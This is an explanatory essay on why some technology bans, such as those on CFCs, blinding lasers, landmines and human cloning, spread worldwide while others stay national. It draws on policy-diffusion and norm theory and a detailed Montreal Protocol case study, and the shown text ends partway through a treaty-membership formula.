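# Why some technology bans become global and others stay local

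## What a technology ban is, and how to tell whether it has spread

A technology ban is a rule that forbids making, holding or using a technology, or forbids one particular use of it. Under licensing, by contrast, an authority allows the activity on conditions, as governments do with medicines, pesticides and civil nuclear reactors. Bans are rarer than licences, and some spread much further than others. Every state in the United Nations has accepted the ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, which destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Most of the large military powers have accepted a ban on lasers built to blind soldiers. Much of Europe and scattered countries elsewhere ban the growing of genetically modified crops, while farmers in North and South America plant them on a vast scale. Many countries have their own laws against cloning a human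 being and against heritable genome editing, which means changing the genes of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. No global treaty covers either practice.

The same question now arises for artificial intelligence. Campaigners and some governments want international "red lines", which are absolute limits on what AI systems may do or what people may use them for. One proposal concerns autonomous weapons, which, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action, and another concerns AI systems that copy themselves to other computers without human permission. Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. The law professor Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*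 (2026) that the treaty's 128 parties could not agree in November 2026 on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

### The forms a ban can take

The simplest form of technology ban is a national law, which courts and inspectors enforce against anyone in the country, whether a clinic, a farmer or a chemical firm. The law mostly doesn't apply abroad. The United States prohibits three-person IVF, a fertility technique that uses genetic material from a second woman, but clinics in countries without such a ban sell it to patients who travel there.

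States can also bind one another by treaty. A regional treaty covers a group of neighbours. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention of 1997, for example, forbids medical interventions that aim to change the genome of a person's descendants, and it binds only the European states that have ratified it. A global treaty, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on CFCs, is open to every state. Treaties place duties on governments, so a state that joins one usually has to pass a national law before the rule applies to its companies and laboratories.

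A declaration of the UN General Assembly carries less legal weight than a treaty. Each member state has one vote, and the text recommends conduct without obliging anyone to follow it. The Assembly's 2005 declaration on human cloning is an example.

A moratorium is a ban, often voluntary, that is intended to last only until stated conditions are met. Nuclear testing is one example. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because some of the states that must ratify it have not done so. Most nuclear-armed states nevertheless announced that they would stop testing, and between 1999 and 2017 only North Korea exploded a nuclear device.

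Customary law has no founding text. It grows out of what states do over time in the belief that the law requires it, and it can bind a state that never signed anything. Lawyers commonly treat the ban on using poison gas in war as customary law. Some restraint has no legal standing at all. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes tacit agreements among the forms of arms control. In a tacit agreement, each side holds back because the other does, and nobody writes the understanding down.

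Bans also differ in which acts they forbid. The 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines, the small mines that a person sets off by stepping on them, prohibits their use, production, stockpiling and transfer, and requires states to destroy the mines they hold. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is narrower. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with corrective lenses. Both agreements are commonly called weapons bans, but the protocol doesn't forbid states to build or store the lasers.

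### Signing, ratifying and being bound

A treaty binds a state only if the state consents. A state that signs a treaty endorses the text, but while it decides whether to join, it must only avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It accepts the treaty's full obligations when it ratifies, in many countries after a vote in parliament. A state that did not sign in time can accede, which has the same effect in one step. Either way, it becomes a state party. The treaty enters into force, and its obligations apply, once enough states have ratified.

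States can go decades without ratifying a treaty they have signed. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list maintained by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, shows that fifty states signed the CCW in the twelve months after it opened in April 1981. Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam were among them but have never ratified it. The Marshall Islands signed the mine ban treaty in 1997 and became a party only in 2025. A newspaper's count of "signatories" may therefore include states that have almost no obligations under the treaty.

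Some treaties let a state pick its obligations. The CCW has separate protocols for particular weapons, and a state that joins must accept at least two. In March 2025 UNODA listed 128 parties to the convention, 121 to the protocol on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and 111 to the protocol on blinding lasers. South Korea is a party to the convention, but the list does not mark it as a party to the laser protocol. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) explains that under the Montreal Protocol, an amendment that adds new substances needs fresh ratifications, while an adjustment, which tightens the schedule for a substance already on the list, takes effect automatically. The newest amendment, agreed at Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs in many uses. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, counted 163 ratifications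 in late 2024, and there were 173 by July 2026. The Montreal Protocol's near-universal membership therefore overstates how many states have accepted its rules on hydrofluorocarbons.

States can also leave a ban, though the mine ban requires six months' notice. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, recorded that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania stopped being bound on 27 December 2025, when that period ran out, with Finland and Poland due to follow in January and February 2026. Ukraine remains legally bound, although in July 2025, during its war with Russia, it announced that it was suspending its obligations under the convention while staying a party. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the other parties rejected this, concluding that the convention applies at all times, including during armed conflict, and has no provision for suspension.

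However, Ukraine has not kept to the rule. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that researchers for the campaign against mines found Ukraine had been using them. Treaties also do not directly restrain armed groups fighting their own government. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists ten states parties where such groups had laid mines, including Colombia, Mali and Nigeria. The number of parties to a treaty therefore measures legal commitment, and conduct has to be checked separately.

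### Breadth and depth

Judging how far a ban has spread requires measuring both its breadth and its depth. Breadth is how many states accept the ban. Depth is whether the capable states, meaning those able to make or use the technology, accept it and comply with it.

Breadth alone can mislead because every party counts equally. Liechtenstein and the Holy See each add as much to the laser protocol's total as Russia does. A treaty could have 150 parties and still lack every state that makes the weapon. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 2017, comes close to this, since no nuclear-armed state has joined. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) classes 33 of the 45 states in Asia, or 73 per cent, as parties, signatories or other supporters. The region's five nuclear-armed states, China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan,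 all oppose the treaty, as do Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection.

Depth can be measured roughly by weighting states by their share of the activity. The Arms Trade Treaty Secretariat does this for its treaty, which regulates weapons exports but does not ban them. Of the fifty largest arms exporters in 2021–2025, 33 (66 per cent) were parties, but they accounted for only 43 per cent of the global arms trade. Another 48.5 per cent came from exporters that had signed without ratifying, mainly the United States. Counting major exporters without weighting them therefore makes the treaty look deeper than it is, and counting signatories as members would hide the problem almost entirely.

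A ban can also have depth without breadth. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, which held nearly all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, signed a treaty to destroy theirs and build no more. Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control becomes more feasible when fewer states have to agree, and the two superpowers reached several agreements that worked despite their hostility. An unwritten understanding among a few capable states can in principle do as much as a treaty, but it gives them no agreed text for settling disputes about what they promised.

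A ban that covers only a few states is vulnerable when more states become able to use the technology. China, which the 1987 treaty did not cover, later built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it, and American officials cited China's missiles as a further reason. Broad membership therefore matters even when most members cannot use the technology today, because some may be able to use it later or may host firms that want to escape the ban.

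A ban's depth depends on what states do as well as what they sign. Scharre and Lamberth call an arms control measure successful when it restrains how states develop, stockpile, deploy or use a weapon. They treat success as a matter of degree, because few agreements have no violations, and they note that some hold for a period and then collapse when technology or politics changes. By this standard, a tacit agreement that armies observe counts for more than a formal treaty they ignore. But when no army uses a weapon, an outsider cannot always tell whether the ban is holding or no army wanted the weapon.

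### Six bans compared

The table applies both measures to six technologies. The figure for anti-personnel mines comes from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Implementation Support Unit's *Statement from the Convention President on Lebanon's Accession to Mine Ban Convention* (2026). The figure for heritable genome editing comes from *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020), a survey of policies in 106 countries. That figure counts national rules ranging from criminal statutes to guidelines.

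| Technology | Year | Legal form | States bound in 2026 | Are the capable states in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1987 | Global treaty (Montreal Protocol) | 197, plus the European Union | Yes |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | Global treaty (Protocol IV of the CCW) | 111 (March 2025 count) | Mostly. China, France, India, Israel, Russia, the UK and the US are in; Iran, North Korea and South Korea are not |
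| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 | Global treaty | 162 | Partly. Many former producers in Europe are in; China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the US are not |
| Reproductive cloning | 1998 (European protocol); 2005 (UN declaration) | Non-binding UN declaration, regional protocol, national laws | None by global treaty; about two dozen by the European protocol | Mostly, through their own laws; the US has no federal statute |
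| Heritable genome editing | 1997 (Oviedo Convention) | Regional treaty, national laws and guidelines | None by global treaty; 75 countries prohibited it in 2020 | Mostly, through their own rules; no country expressly permitted it in 2020 |
| Genetically modified crops (growing them) | 1990s onwards; 2015 (EU opt-out law) | National laws, with an EU law that lets members refuse cultivation | None by global treaty; 17 EU members opted out for their whole territory in 2015 | No. Argentina, Brazil, Canada and the US grow them widely |

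Ranking bans by membership alone would be misleading, as the two weapons rows show. The mine ban has 51 more parties than the laser protocol, and more than 80 per cent of the world's states belong to it. Yet Landmine Monitor still lists twelve states outside the treaty that develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, including China, India, Pakistan and Russia. All four belong to the laser protocol, despite its smaller membership. The lower rows need more caution because a national ban binds a country's own residents but creates no duty towards other states. A parliament can therefore repeal it without breaking a promise to them.

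### Seven factors to test

Scholars of arms control have drawn up several lists of what makes a ban succeed. Scharre and Lamberth summarise two of them. Sean Watts, a legal scholar, names six properties of a weapon that affect its resistance to regulation:

- its effectiveness
- its novelty
- how widely armies have deployed it
- whether military hospitals can treat the wounds it causes
- how far it disrupts the social or military order
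- its notoriety

Rebecca Crootof, also a legal scholar, names eight factors that bear on bans in particular. They include the weapon's military usefulness, whether anything else can do the same job, the clarity of the rule, and the number and identity of the states that support it. Watts and Crootof agree that effectiveness matters most. Scharre and Lamberth reduce the question to whether states want the restraint and whether they can make it work. The first depends on how useful and how horrible the weapon seems to them. The second depends on how clear the line is, whether armies can comply with it, whether others can check that they do, and how many states must agree.

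These lists concern weapons. Neither Watts nor Crootof has an entry for trade penalties or for payments to poorer countries, which can matter a good deal when the technology is a refrigerant or a seed. The seven factors below borrow from their work and widen it to cover civilian technologies. They are hypotheses, which the cases will test. A ban is more likely to spread widely, and to hold among capable states, when:

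1. states lose little by giving the technology up;
2. states suffer harm when others keep the technology, and so have a reason to want those others inside the ban;
3. joining brings rewards, or staying out brings penalties;
4. the line between what the ban forbids and what it allows is easy to state;
5. other states can see a breach;
6. capable states support the ban;
7. using the technology carries a stigma, a shared judgement that it is shameful whatever its usefulness.

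For the sixth factor, "support" means that, before the outcome was known, capable states proposed the ban, pressed others to accept it, or had begun to give up the technology before negotiations ended. If it meant only that capable states had joined, the factor would restate the definition of depth instead of helping to predict it.

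## How a ban passes from one country to the next

The seven factors describe a ban and the states that must decide on it, but governments also watch one another. Political scientists use the term diffusion when one country's adoption of a rule makes other countries more likely to adopt it. Much of the research concerns tax cuts, privatisation and trade, not bans. *Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), the opening article of a journal issue on the worldwide spread of markets and democracy, contrasts diffusion with the assumption that each government decides alone, based on its own circumstances. It distinguishes four channels through which one government's choice can affect another's: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Each channel leads to different expectations about bans.

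### The four channels

Coercion occurs when a powerful country changes a weaker one's incentives, using force, aid, market access or its influence over bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble. It can happen without a threat, as when the United States and Canada agreed a free trade area and Mexico had little choice but to open its own economy. A ban that spreads by coercion should move fastest among countries that depend on a state that wants it, and should stall among those that depend on a state that sells the technology. Simmons and colleagues argue that to show coercion, a researcher must identify the powerful state, establish that it favours the policy and trace how it applied pressure. Even then the evidence can mislead, since some governments may accept IMF loans precisely because they want outsiders to impose the conditions.

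Competition spreads policies between economic equals. A government that cuts a tax or drops a regulation may draw investment and export orders away from similar countries, which then have reason to follow. Competition usually discourages bans, because a country that forbids a product loses business to those that still allow it. Each country may therefore wait for its rivals to move, and a ban that all of them would accept together may never start. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, hypothesize that a government is less likely to adopt a restriction if customers or firms would leave for neighbours without one. Armies face a similar problem if they give up a useful weapon that a rival keeps. Once enough countries have joined a ban, trade penalties on those outside it can reverse the pressure, as they did for CFCs.

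Learning changes what officials believe a policy will do. If a country bans a chemical and its factories switch to a substitute without much trouble, officials elsewhere can revise their estimate of how disruptive a ban would be. A pre-emptive ban, agreed before the technology is in wide use, gives them far less evidence, because nobody has yet seen the harm or the lost benefit. Governments also learn selectively. Simmons and colleagues describe research by Chang Kil Lee and David Strang, which found that governments in rich countries responded to evidence that cutting public employment helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors helped growth. A government that already distrusts a technology may likewise accept reports of its dangers and discount evidence in its favour.

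Emulation means copying a government because of who it is. In Shipan and Volden's example, a child who avoids a hot stove after seeing someone burned is learning, while one who jumps off a garage roof because an older brother did is emulating. Countries may copy those they admire or those that share their language, religion or history. Bans that spread this way should add countries faster than they change what those countries do, because a country gives up little by renouncing a technology it never had. Similarly, many countries ratified labour treaties on welfare rights, but Strang and Patricia Chang found that ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries.

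### Measuring influence

Researchers commonly study diffusion with event-history analysis. They follow each country year by year until it adopts the policy, then remove it from the data, because it is no longer a candidate for adoption. One form of the model is:

hᵢ(t) = h₀(t) · exp(βxᵢ + ρ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t−1))

- hᵢ(t) is the hazard, here the chance that country i adopts the ban in year t, given that it has not done so already.
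- h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which can change from year to year but is the same for every country.
- xᵢ stands for country i's own characteristics, such as its income or the size of the industry that the ban would close, and β for how strongly they matter.
- yⱼ(t−1) equals 1 if country j had the ban by the end of the previous year, and 0 if it did not.
- wᵢⱼ is the weight of country j in country i's decision. The weights for each country add up to 1, and a country gives no weight to itself.
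- Σⱼ means "add up over all countries j", so the whole term Σⱼ wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t−1) is the share of country i's peers, by weight, that already have the ban.
- ρ (rho) is the strength of peer influence. At zero, peers make no difference. A positive value means that their bans encourage adoption, and a negative value that they discourage it.
- exp is the exponential function, which turns the sum in the brackets into a multiplier.

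Suppose that a country with no banning peers has a 2 per cent chance of adopting a ban in any year, and that ρ is 2. When half of its peers, by weight, have the ban, the multiplier is exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, and the yearly chance rises to about 5.4 per cent. If the peer share stays at one half, the chance of adopting within ten years is about 43 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁰) for a country with no banning peers. In practice each adoption raises the share for other countries, and if every peer had the ban, the yearly chance would be almost 15 per cent.

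Researchers choose the weights according to the channel they want to test. To test competition, they give a high weight to countries that sell similar goods to the same customers. To test emulation, they might give a high weight to countries that share a language or religion. Simmons and colleagues report that Zachary Elkins, Andrew Guzman and Beth Simmons used this method to study bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Developing countries were much more likely to sign when their closest competitors had signed, while region, common language and colonial history had no detectable effect.

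Countries that ban a technology around the same time, or near one another, may not be influencing each other. Their governments may be reacting to the same event. After scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, many countries passed laws against cloning people, and they might have done so independently. Similar countries may also reach the same decision separately because they have similar farms, voters or churches. When a policy spreads by influence, adoptions typically start slowly, speed up and then level off, forming an S-shaped curve. The same curve can arise without influence if one trend pushes countries towards a ban and some are readier to act than others.

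The model accounts for part of this. The baseline h₀(t) absorbs shocks that affect every country equally, and xᵢ absorbs the similarities that a researcher has measured. A shock confined to one group of peers is harder to handle because it can inflate the estimate of ρ. For example, the five countries that withdrew from the mine ban all border Russia and decided to leave after it invaded Ukraine. The common threat could explain the cluster, but the countries may also have influenced each other, since the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states jointly announced in March 2025 that they recommended leaving. Gilardi (2016) notes that researchers can study the abandonment of policies as diffusion too. Peer ties can also result from shared preferences. Latin American governments that sent students to Chicago to learn free-market economics may have done so because they already wanted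 free-market policies.

### Smoking restrictions in American cities

Shipan and Volden's study is among the few to test all four channels on a restriction. It covers the years 1975 to 2000 and the 675 American cities that had at least 50,000 people in 2000. Shipan and Volden recorded when each city first restricted smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and young people's access to cigarettes. They controlled for factors including city size, income, education, the share of smokers in the state and the strength of tobacco lobbyists. They report results as odds, the chance that a city adopts a restriction divided by the chance that it does not.

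Competition slowed the spread of smoking restrictions. For each city, the study compared the population of cities within ten miles that had no such rule with the city's own population. A one-standard-deviation increase in this ratio went with 33 per cent lower odds of adoption. The effect was strongest in small cities and disappeared at about 147,000 people. The study found no sign that cities held back in order to attract smokers from neighbours with restrictions. City officials seem to have feared losing customers more than they hoped to gain them. If national governments think the same way, the main obstacle to a ban is the risk of moving first, which a simultaneous agreement can remove.

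Imitation appeared strong at first, as a city was three times as likely to adopt a restriction if its nearest larger neighbour had one. Much of this turned out to be learning, and the estimate fell by more than half once the model included the other channels. The remaining effect was 59 per cent higher odds of adoption for a city of 50,000 people, and it disappeared in cities of about 1.2 million. Imitation also faded with time. With neighbours' policies from two years earlier in the model, its effect fell by nearly half, while the effects of learning and competition fell by less than a quarter.

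Coercion came from state governments, which mostly used it to block restrictions. Where state law barred cities from passing their own rules, the odds of a local restriction fell by 94 per cent. The tobacco industry sought such laws because it was losing in the cities. In the three months before North Carolina's law took effect, local authorities passed 89 new rules, compared with 16 in all the years before.

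The evidence for learning is weaker than it looks. Shipan and Volden measured the share of a state's population that other cities' restrictions already covered. Before they controlled for the other channels, each rise of ten percentage points in that share was associated with 49 per cent higher odds of adoption. The share shows how much officials could have learned, but not whether they looked at what other cities had done. It may also reflect campaigners who worked in several cities at once. The findings may not apply to countries either, because no authority above national governments can forbid them to ban something, and a laboratory or a chemical plant can relocate much further than a restaurant's customers will drive.

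*Bottom-Up Federalism* (2006) tested whether city restrictions made a state law more likely, by building momentum, or less likely, by relieving the pressure to act. A summary from the University of Michigan's Ford School, *Health policy diffusion both horizontal and vertical*, reports that local rules led to state laws where the legislature was professional and health campaigners were well organised. National bans could likewise build support for a treaty or make one seem unnecessary.

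### The life cycle of a norm

Event-history models treat the strength of influence as constant. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink proposed that it changes as a norm, a shared standard of appropriate behaviour, gains followers. In the first stage, emergence, committed individuals and organisations persuade some governments to adopt the norm, usually against an older idea of what is proper. If enough states accept it, the norm reaches a tipping point and a cascade follows, in which governments adopt it even without pressure at home because they want to be seen as legitimate, to belong, or to think well of themselves. In the final stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it, as most governments have with the norm against slavery.

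Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of states have adopted it. Their main evidence was women's suffrage. Campaigners needed more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to win over the first twenty states, roughly a third of all states at the time. About 48 more followed in the next twenty years. The ban on anti-personnel mines spread much faster. Some 60 states supported it by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

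The share of states that adopt a ban does not by itself determine whether the rest follow. Well over a third of the world's states have signed or joined the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has. Finnemore and Sikkink also required the early adopters to include "critical" states, without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. They thought that the decisions of Britain and France, both landmine producers, may have helped set off the 1997 cascade of support for a landmine ban, which went ahead without the United States. For a weapons ban, the critical states are largely those able to make or use the weapon. But a researcher who decides which states were critical only after seeing the outcome can make almost any case fit. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. Women's suffrage may also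 be a poor guide to technology bans, because a state that granted it lost no trade or military strength to neighbours that refused.

### Norms that never formed, and norms in decline

A theory drawn mainly from norms that succeeded can miss the causes of failure. Rosert (2018) compared incendiary weapons, such as napalm, with cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Delegates negotiating the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) considered both particularly inhumane, but the 1980 convention restricted incendiary weapons and had no specific rules on cluster munitions. Rosert attributes the difference to salience, the amount of attention an issue receives, which affects whether campaigners take it up and whether governments feel pressure to act.

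Cluster munitions did not get their own treaty until 2008. *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a project page from the Frankfurt peace research institute HSFK, describes Rosert's argument that the norms against incendiary weapons and landmines helped cause the delay. A norm against one weapon can make another seem acceptable. Diffusion models leave out this effect because they count only adoptions of the same rule.

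Other scholars doubt that internalisation is permanent. Deitelhoff et al. (2013) observed that researchers had begun to describe norms they once thought stable as eroding or already dead, and examined disputes over the whaling ban as one example. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) uses six cases to illustrate when a challenge abolishes a norm and when the challenge only narrows it. Where a norm was not part of an international negotiating system, states contested it by breaking it.

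A 1936 protocol forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without first bringing the crew and passengers to safety. Germany and the United States both accepted it, and both ignored it in the Second World War. Panke and Petersohn had earlier classified this norm as dead. Percy and Sandholtz (2022) disagree in *Why norms rarely die*, and they raise the same objection about the norms against torture and mercenaries and the norm requiring declarations of war. They argue that states modify or replace such norms, or that the norms become obsolete, and that a norm can survive a great deal of non-compliance because it belongs to a larger body of rules.

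This disagreement is partly about measurement. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), scholars reach competing conclusions because some look at a norm's legal standing, others at compliance, and others at whether states still endorse it in their statements. These measures can give different results, as when Ukraine used mines while still bound by the treaty. For a government deciding whether to give up a weapon, whether its likely enemies comply matters more than whether the norm survives in law.

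## Substitutes and trade penalties: how the CFC ban became universal

Early refrigerators used poisonous or flammable gases. In the late 1920s, researchers at General Motors found that CFCs did the same job without either danger. CFCs were also cheap, and manufacturers began using them in air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids for electronic parts. In the late 1980s governments agreed to restrict them, and eventually every state in the United Nations joined the ban. Costs and trade rules probably contributed more to this than any wish to conform.

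### The ozone hypothesis and the aerosol bans

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where they break apart and release chlorine. Chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Ozone screens out ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Researchers had estimated in 1971 that losing 1 per cent of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases a year.

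Americans used nearly half of the world's CFCs, mostly in spray cans, and their newspapers covered the hypothesis that CFCs damage the ozone layer heavily. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) reports that American shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosols by more than half. Skin cancer was easy to picture, and giving up a spray can was no hardship. In 1975 the consumer goods company Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, and Oregon banned them. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFC propellants nationally except for essential uses, and production of CFCs for aerosols fell by nearly 95 per cent. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans. Pielke, in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, points out that Congress had started with the uses for which substitutes were already on sale.

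The aerosol bans spread no further. Most European governments thought the science too speculative to justify the expense and settled for voluntary codes. Britain earned a good deal of foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. European firms went on selling CFCs for aerosols while American firms could not. American producers lost about 20 per cent of the world market because of the bans, and losses like that make governments reluctant to act first.

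In 1983 the United States began to press for an international ban on CFCs in aerosols. It had already banned them at home, so the proposal would have cost Americans almost nothing. The European Community refused. In March 1985 negotiators in Vienna agreed on a convention that committed its parties to cooperate on research and, in general terms, to protect the ozone layer, but it did not limit any chemicals. Shortly afterwards the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. Scientists had expected a slow decline, and the public reacted before they could agree on whether industrial chlorine or natural conditions had caused the "hole".

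### DuPont before and after 1986

DuPont, the American company that sold CFCs under the name Freon, had more than half of American production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how the company went from fighting regulation to supporting it. In the 1970s DuPont and other producers put $3–5 million into academic research and urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results. A DuPont spokesman estimated that the industries that depended on CFCs accounted for $8 billion a year and 200,000 jobs. But the company also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

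The aerosol ban left American factories with too much capacity, and for more than a decade CFC prices rose no faster than inflation. By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs remained on sale. Reports from the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 cut the forecast of ozone loss to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration showed little interest in new rules. With less pressure to find substitutes, DuPont stopped funding its research on them. When scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, the company had promising chemicals but none ready to sell.

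In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the evidence using newer production figures. Growing CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol market, and almost every scenario they tested produced significant ozone loss. They concluded that the world should hold CFC production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September DuPont publicly supported international limits.

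DuPont said that it had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it also expected to make more money from substitutes. CFCs earned little, and DuPont had to give large customers heavy discounts. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Making them would also require sophisticated chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars in new plants, which few rivals could match. CFCs made up only a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so appliance makers could absorb the increase. But nobody would buy the substitutes while CFCs were available, and only governments could take CFCs off the market.

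A purely American rule was a real possibility, and it would have repeated the aerosol experience. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act, and the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic limits. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, the Reagan administration understood that without a treaty, only American companies would lose the right to use CFCs. DuPont warned that production would move to countries that stayed out of an agreement, and it wanted participation to be as broad as possible.

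Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont had made only limited progress on substitutes, although European producers suspected that it had secretly perfected them. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, dates the expiry of the company's CFC patents to the 1940s, four decades too early to explain a decision in 1986. Other observers have suggested that the patents were about to expire, but DuPont officials denied that this influenced them.

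Commercial interest shaped both which side DuPont took and how far it would go. It first backed a freeze, and it wanted twenty or thirty years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. But producers gave up their best argument against a phase-out when they conceded that substitutes could be ready within about five years. In March 1988 a NASA panel confirmed that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole, and DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

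### The cost-benefit case and the Montreal Protocol

International talks became serious in December 1986, while the American government was still divided over controls. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for an immediate freeze on the chemicals, a prompt cut of at least half, and their near-elimination. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews the cost of regulations, resisted the strong controls that the EPA wanted. According to a senior participant whom Sunstein quotes, a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers changed the debate. It found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, using either the industry's cost estimate or the EPA's. Both the Council and the EPA expected ozone depletion to cause more than five million additional skin cancer deaths by 2165.

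The EPA's 1988 analysis put the protocol's benefits to the United States at about $3.6 trillion, in 1985 dollars, and its costs at $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. These totals depend on the discount rate, the rate at which analysts mark down future benefits, and the EPA's was fairly low. But the benefits were about 170 times the costs, and they would have exceeded the costs at any plausible discount rate.

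Sunstein concludes that the United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country had followed. It therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all cooperated. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a commentary on his article, objects that a country's total costs and benefits don't always determine its policy. The chronology partly supports this objection. Americans had nearly as much at stake in 1982 as in 1987, but in 1982 members of the American delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. By 1987 the estimate of the damage had risen again, and the largest producer had stopped opposing controls.

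The European Community, with France, Italy and Britain most reluctant, argued for waiting until the science was clearer. In September 1987, 24 states and the Community signed a compromise, the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialised countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by about the end of the century.

### How the treaty rewarded members and penalised outsiders

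The protocol limits both the production and the consumption of CFCs, and its definition of consumption has nothing to do with households:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that closes its factories but imports the quantity they used to make has not reduced its consumption. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members, so every tonne it sold them counted against its own allowance.

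Members also agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and later to stop importing products that contain them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The negotiators had planned to extend the import ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, until experts advised that customs officers could not enforce it. Non-members that showed they kept to the limits anyway were exempt, so a state was not penalized merely for failing to ratify. The measures may conflict with world trade rules against discrimination, but no country had complained about them by 1999.

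Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of controlled substances per person a year received a ten-year grace period before the limits applied to them. Because the treaty also restricted trade with non-members, a poor country that wanted to keep using CFCs for a while was better off joining. As a member it could keep buying from the main producers for another decade, while outside the treaty it would gradually lose access to them.

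The protocol could enter into force only when at least eleven states had ratified it and those states accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption in 1986. Ratifying early was safe because a government took on no obligations until states representing most of the market had joined. The second condition also prevented small users, however many ratified, from bringing the treaty into force without the main ones. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989.

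China and India, with huge populations and few refrigerators, had not signed the Montreal Protocol. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India resisted at first because it planned to expand its CFC production. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, a date they later brought forward to 1996. They also set up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' compliance costs. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

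The treaty had about 170 parties by 2000 and 196 in 2009, when it covered every UN member state. Developing countries ended CFC production by 2010, although scientists detected unreported emissions of CFC-11 in 2018. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

### When joining pays

The economist Scott Barrett has used the protocol to explain how a treaty can make countries join that would rather not. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that trade sanctions against outsiders turn membership into a coordination game, in which each player's best choice is to do what enough of the others are doing. A simple version of the argument takes N identical countries. A country joins if

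b − c + t·k/(N−1) > 0

- b is the benefit the country gets from its own cuts.
- c is what the cuts cost it.
- t is what it would lose if every other country refused to trade with it.
- k is the number of other countries already in the treaty, so t·k/(N−1) is the loss it avoids by joining them.

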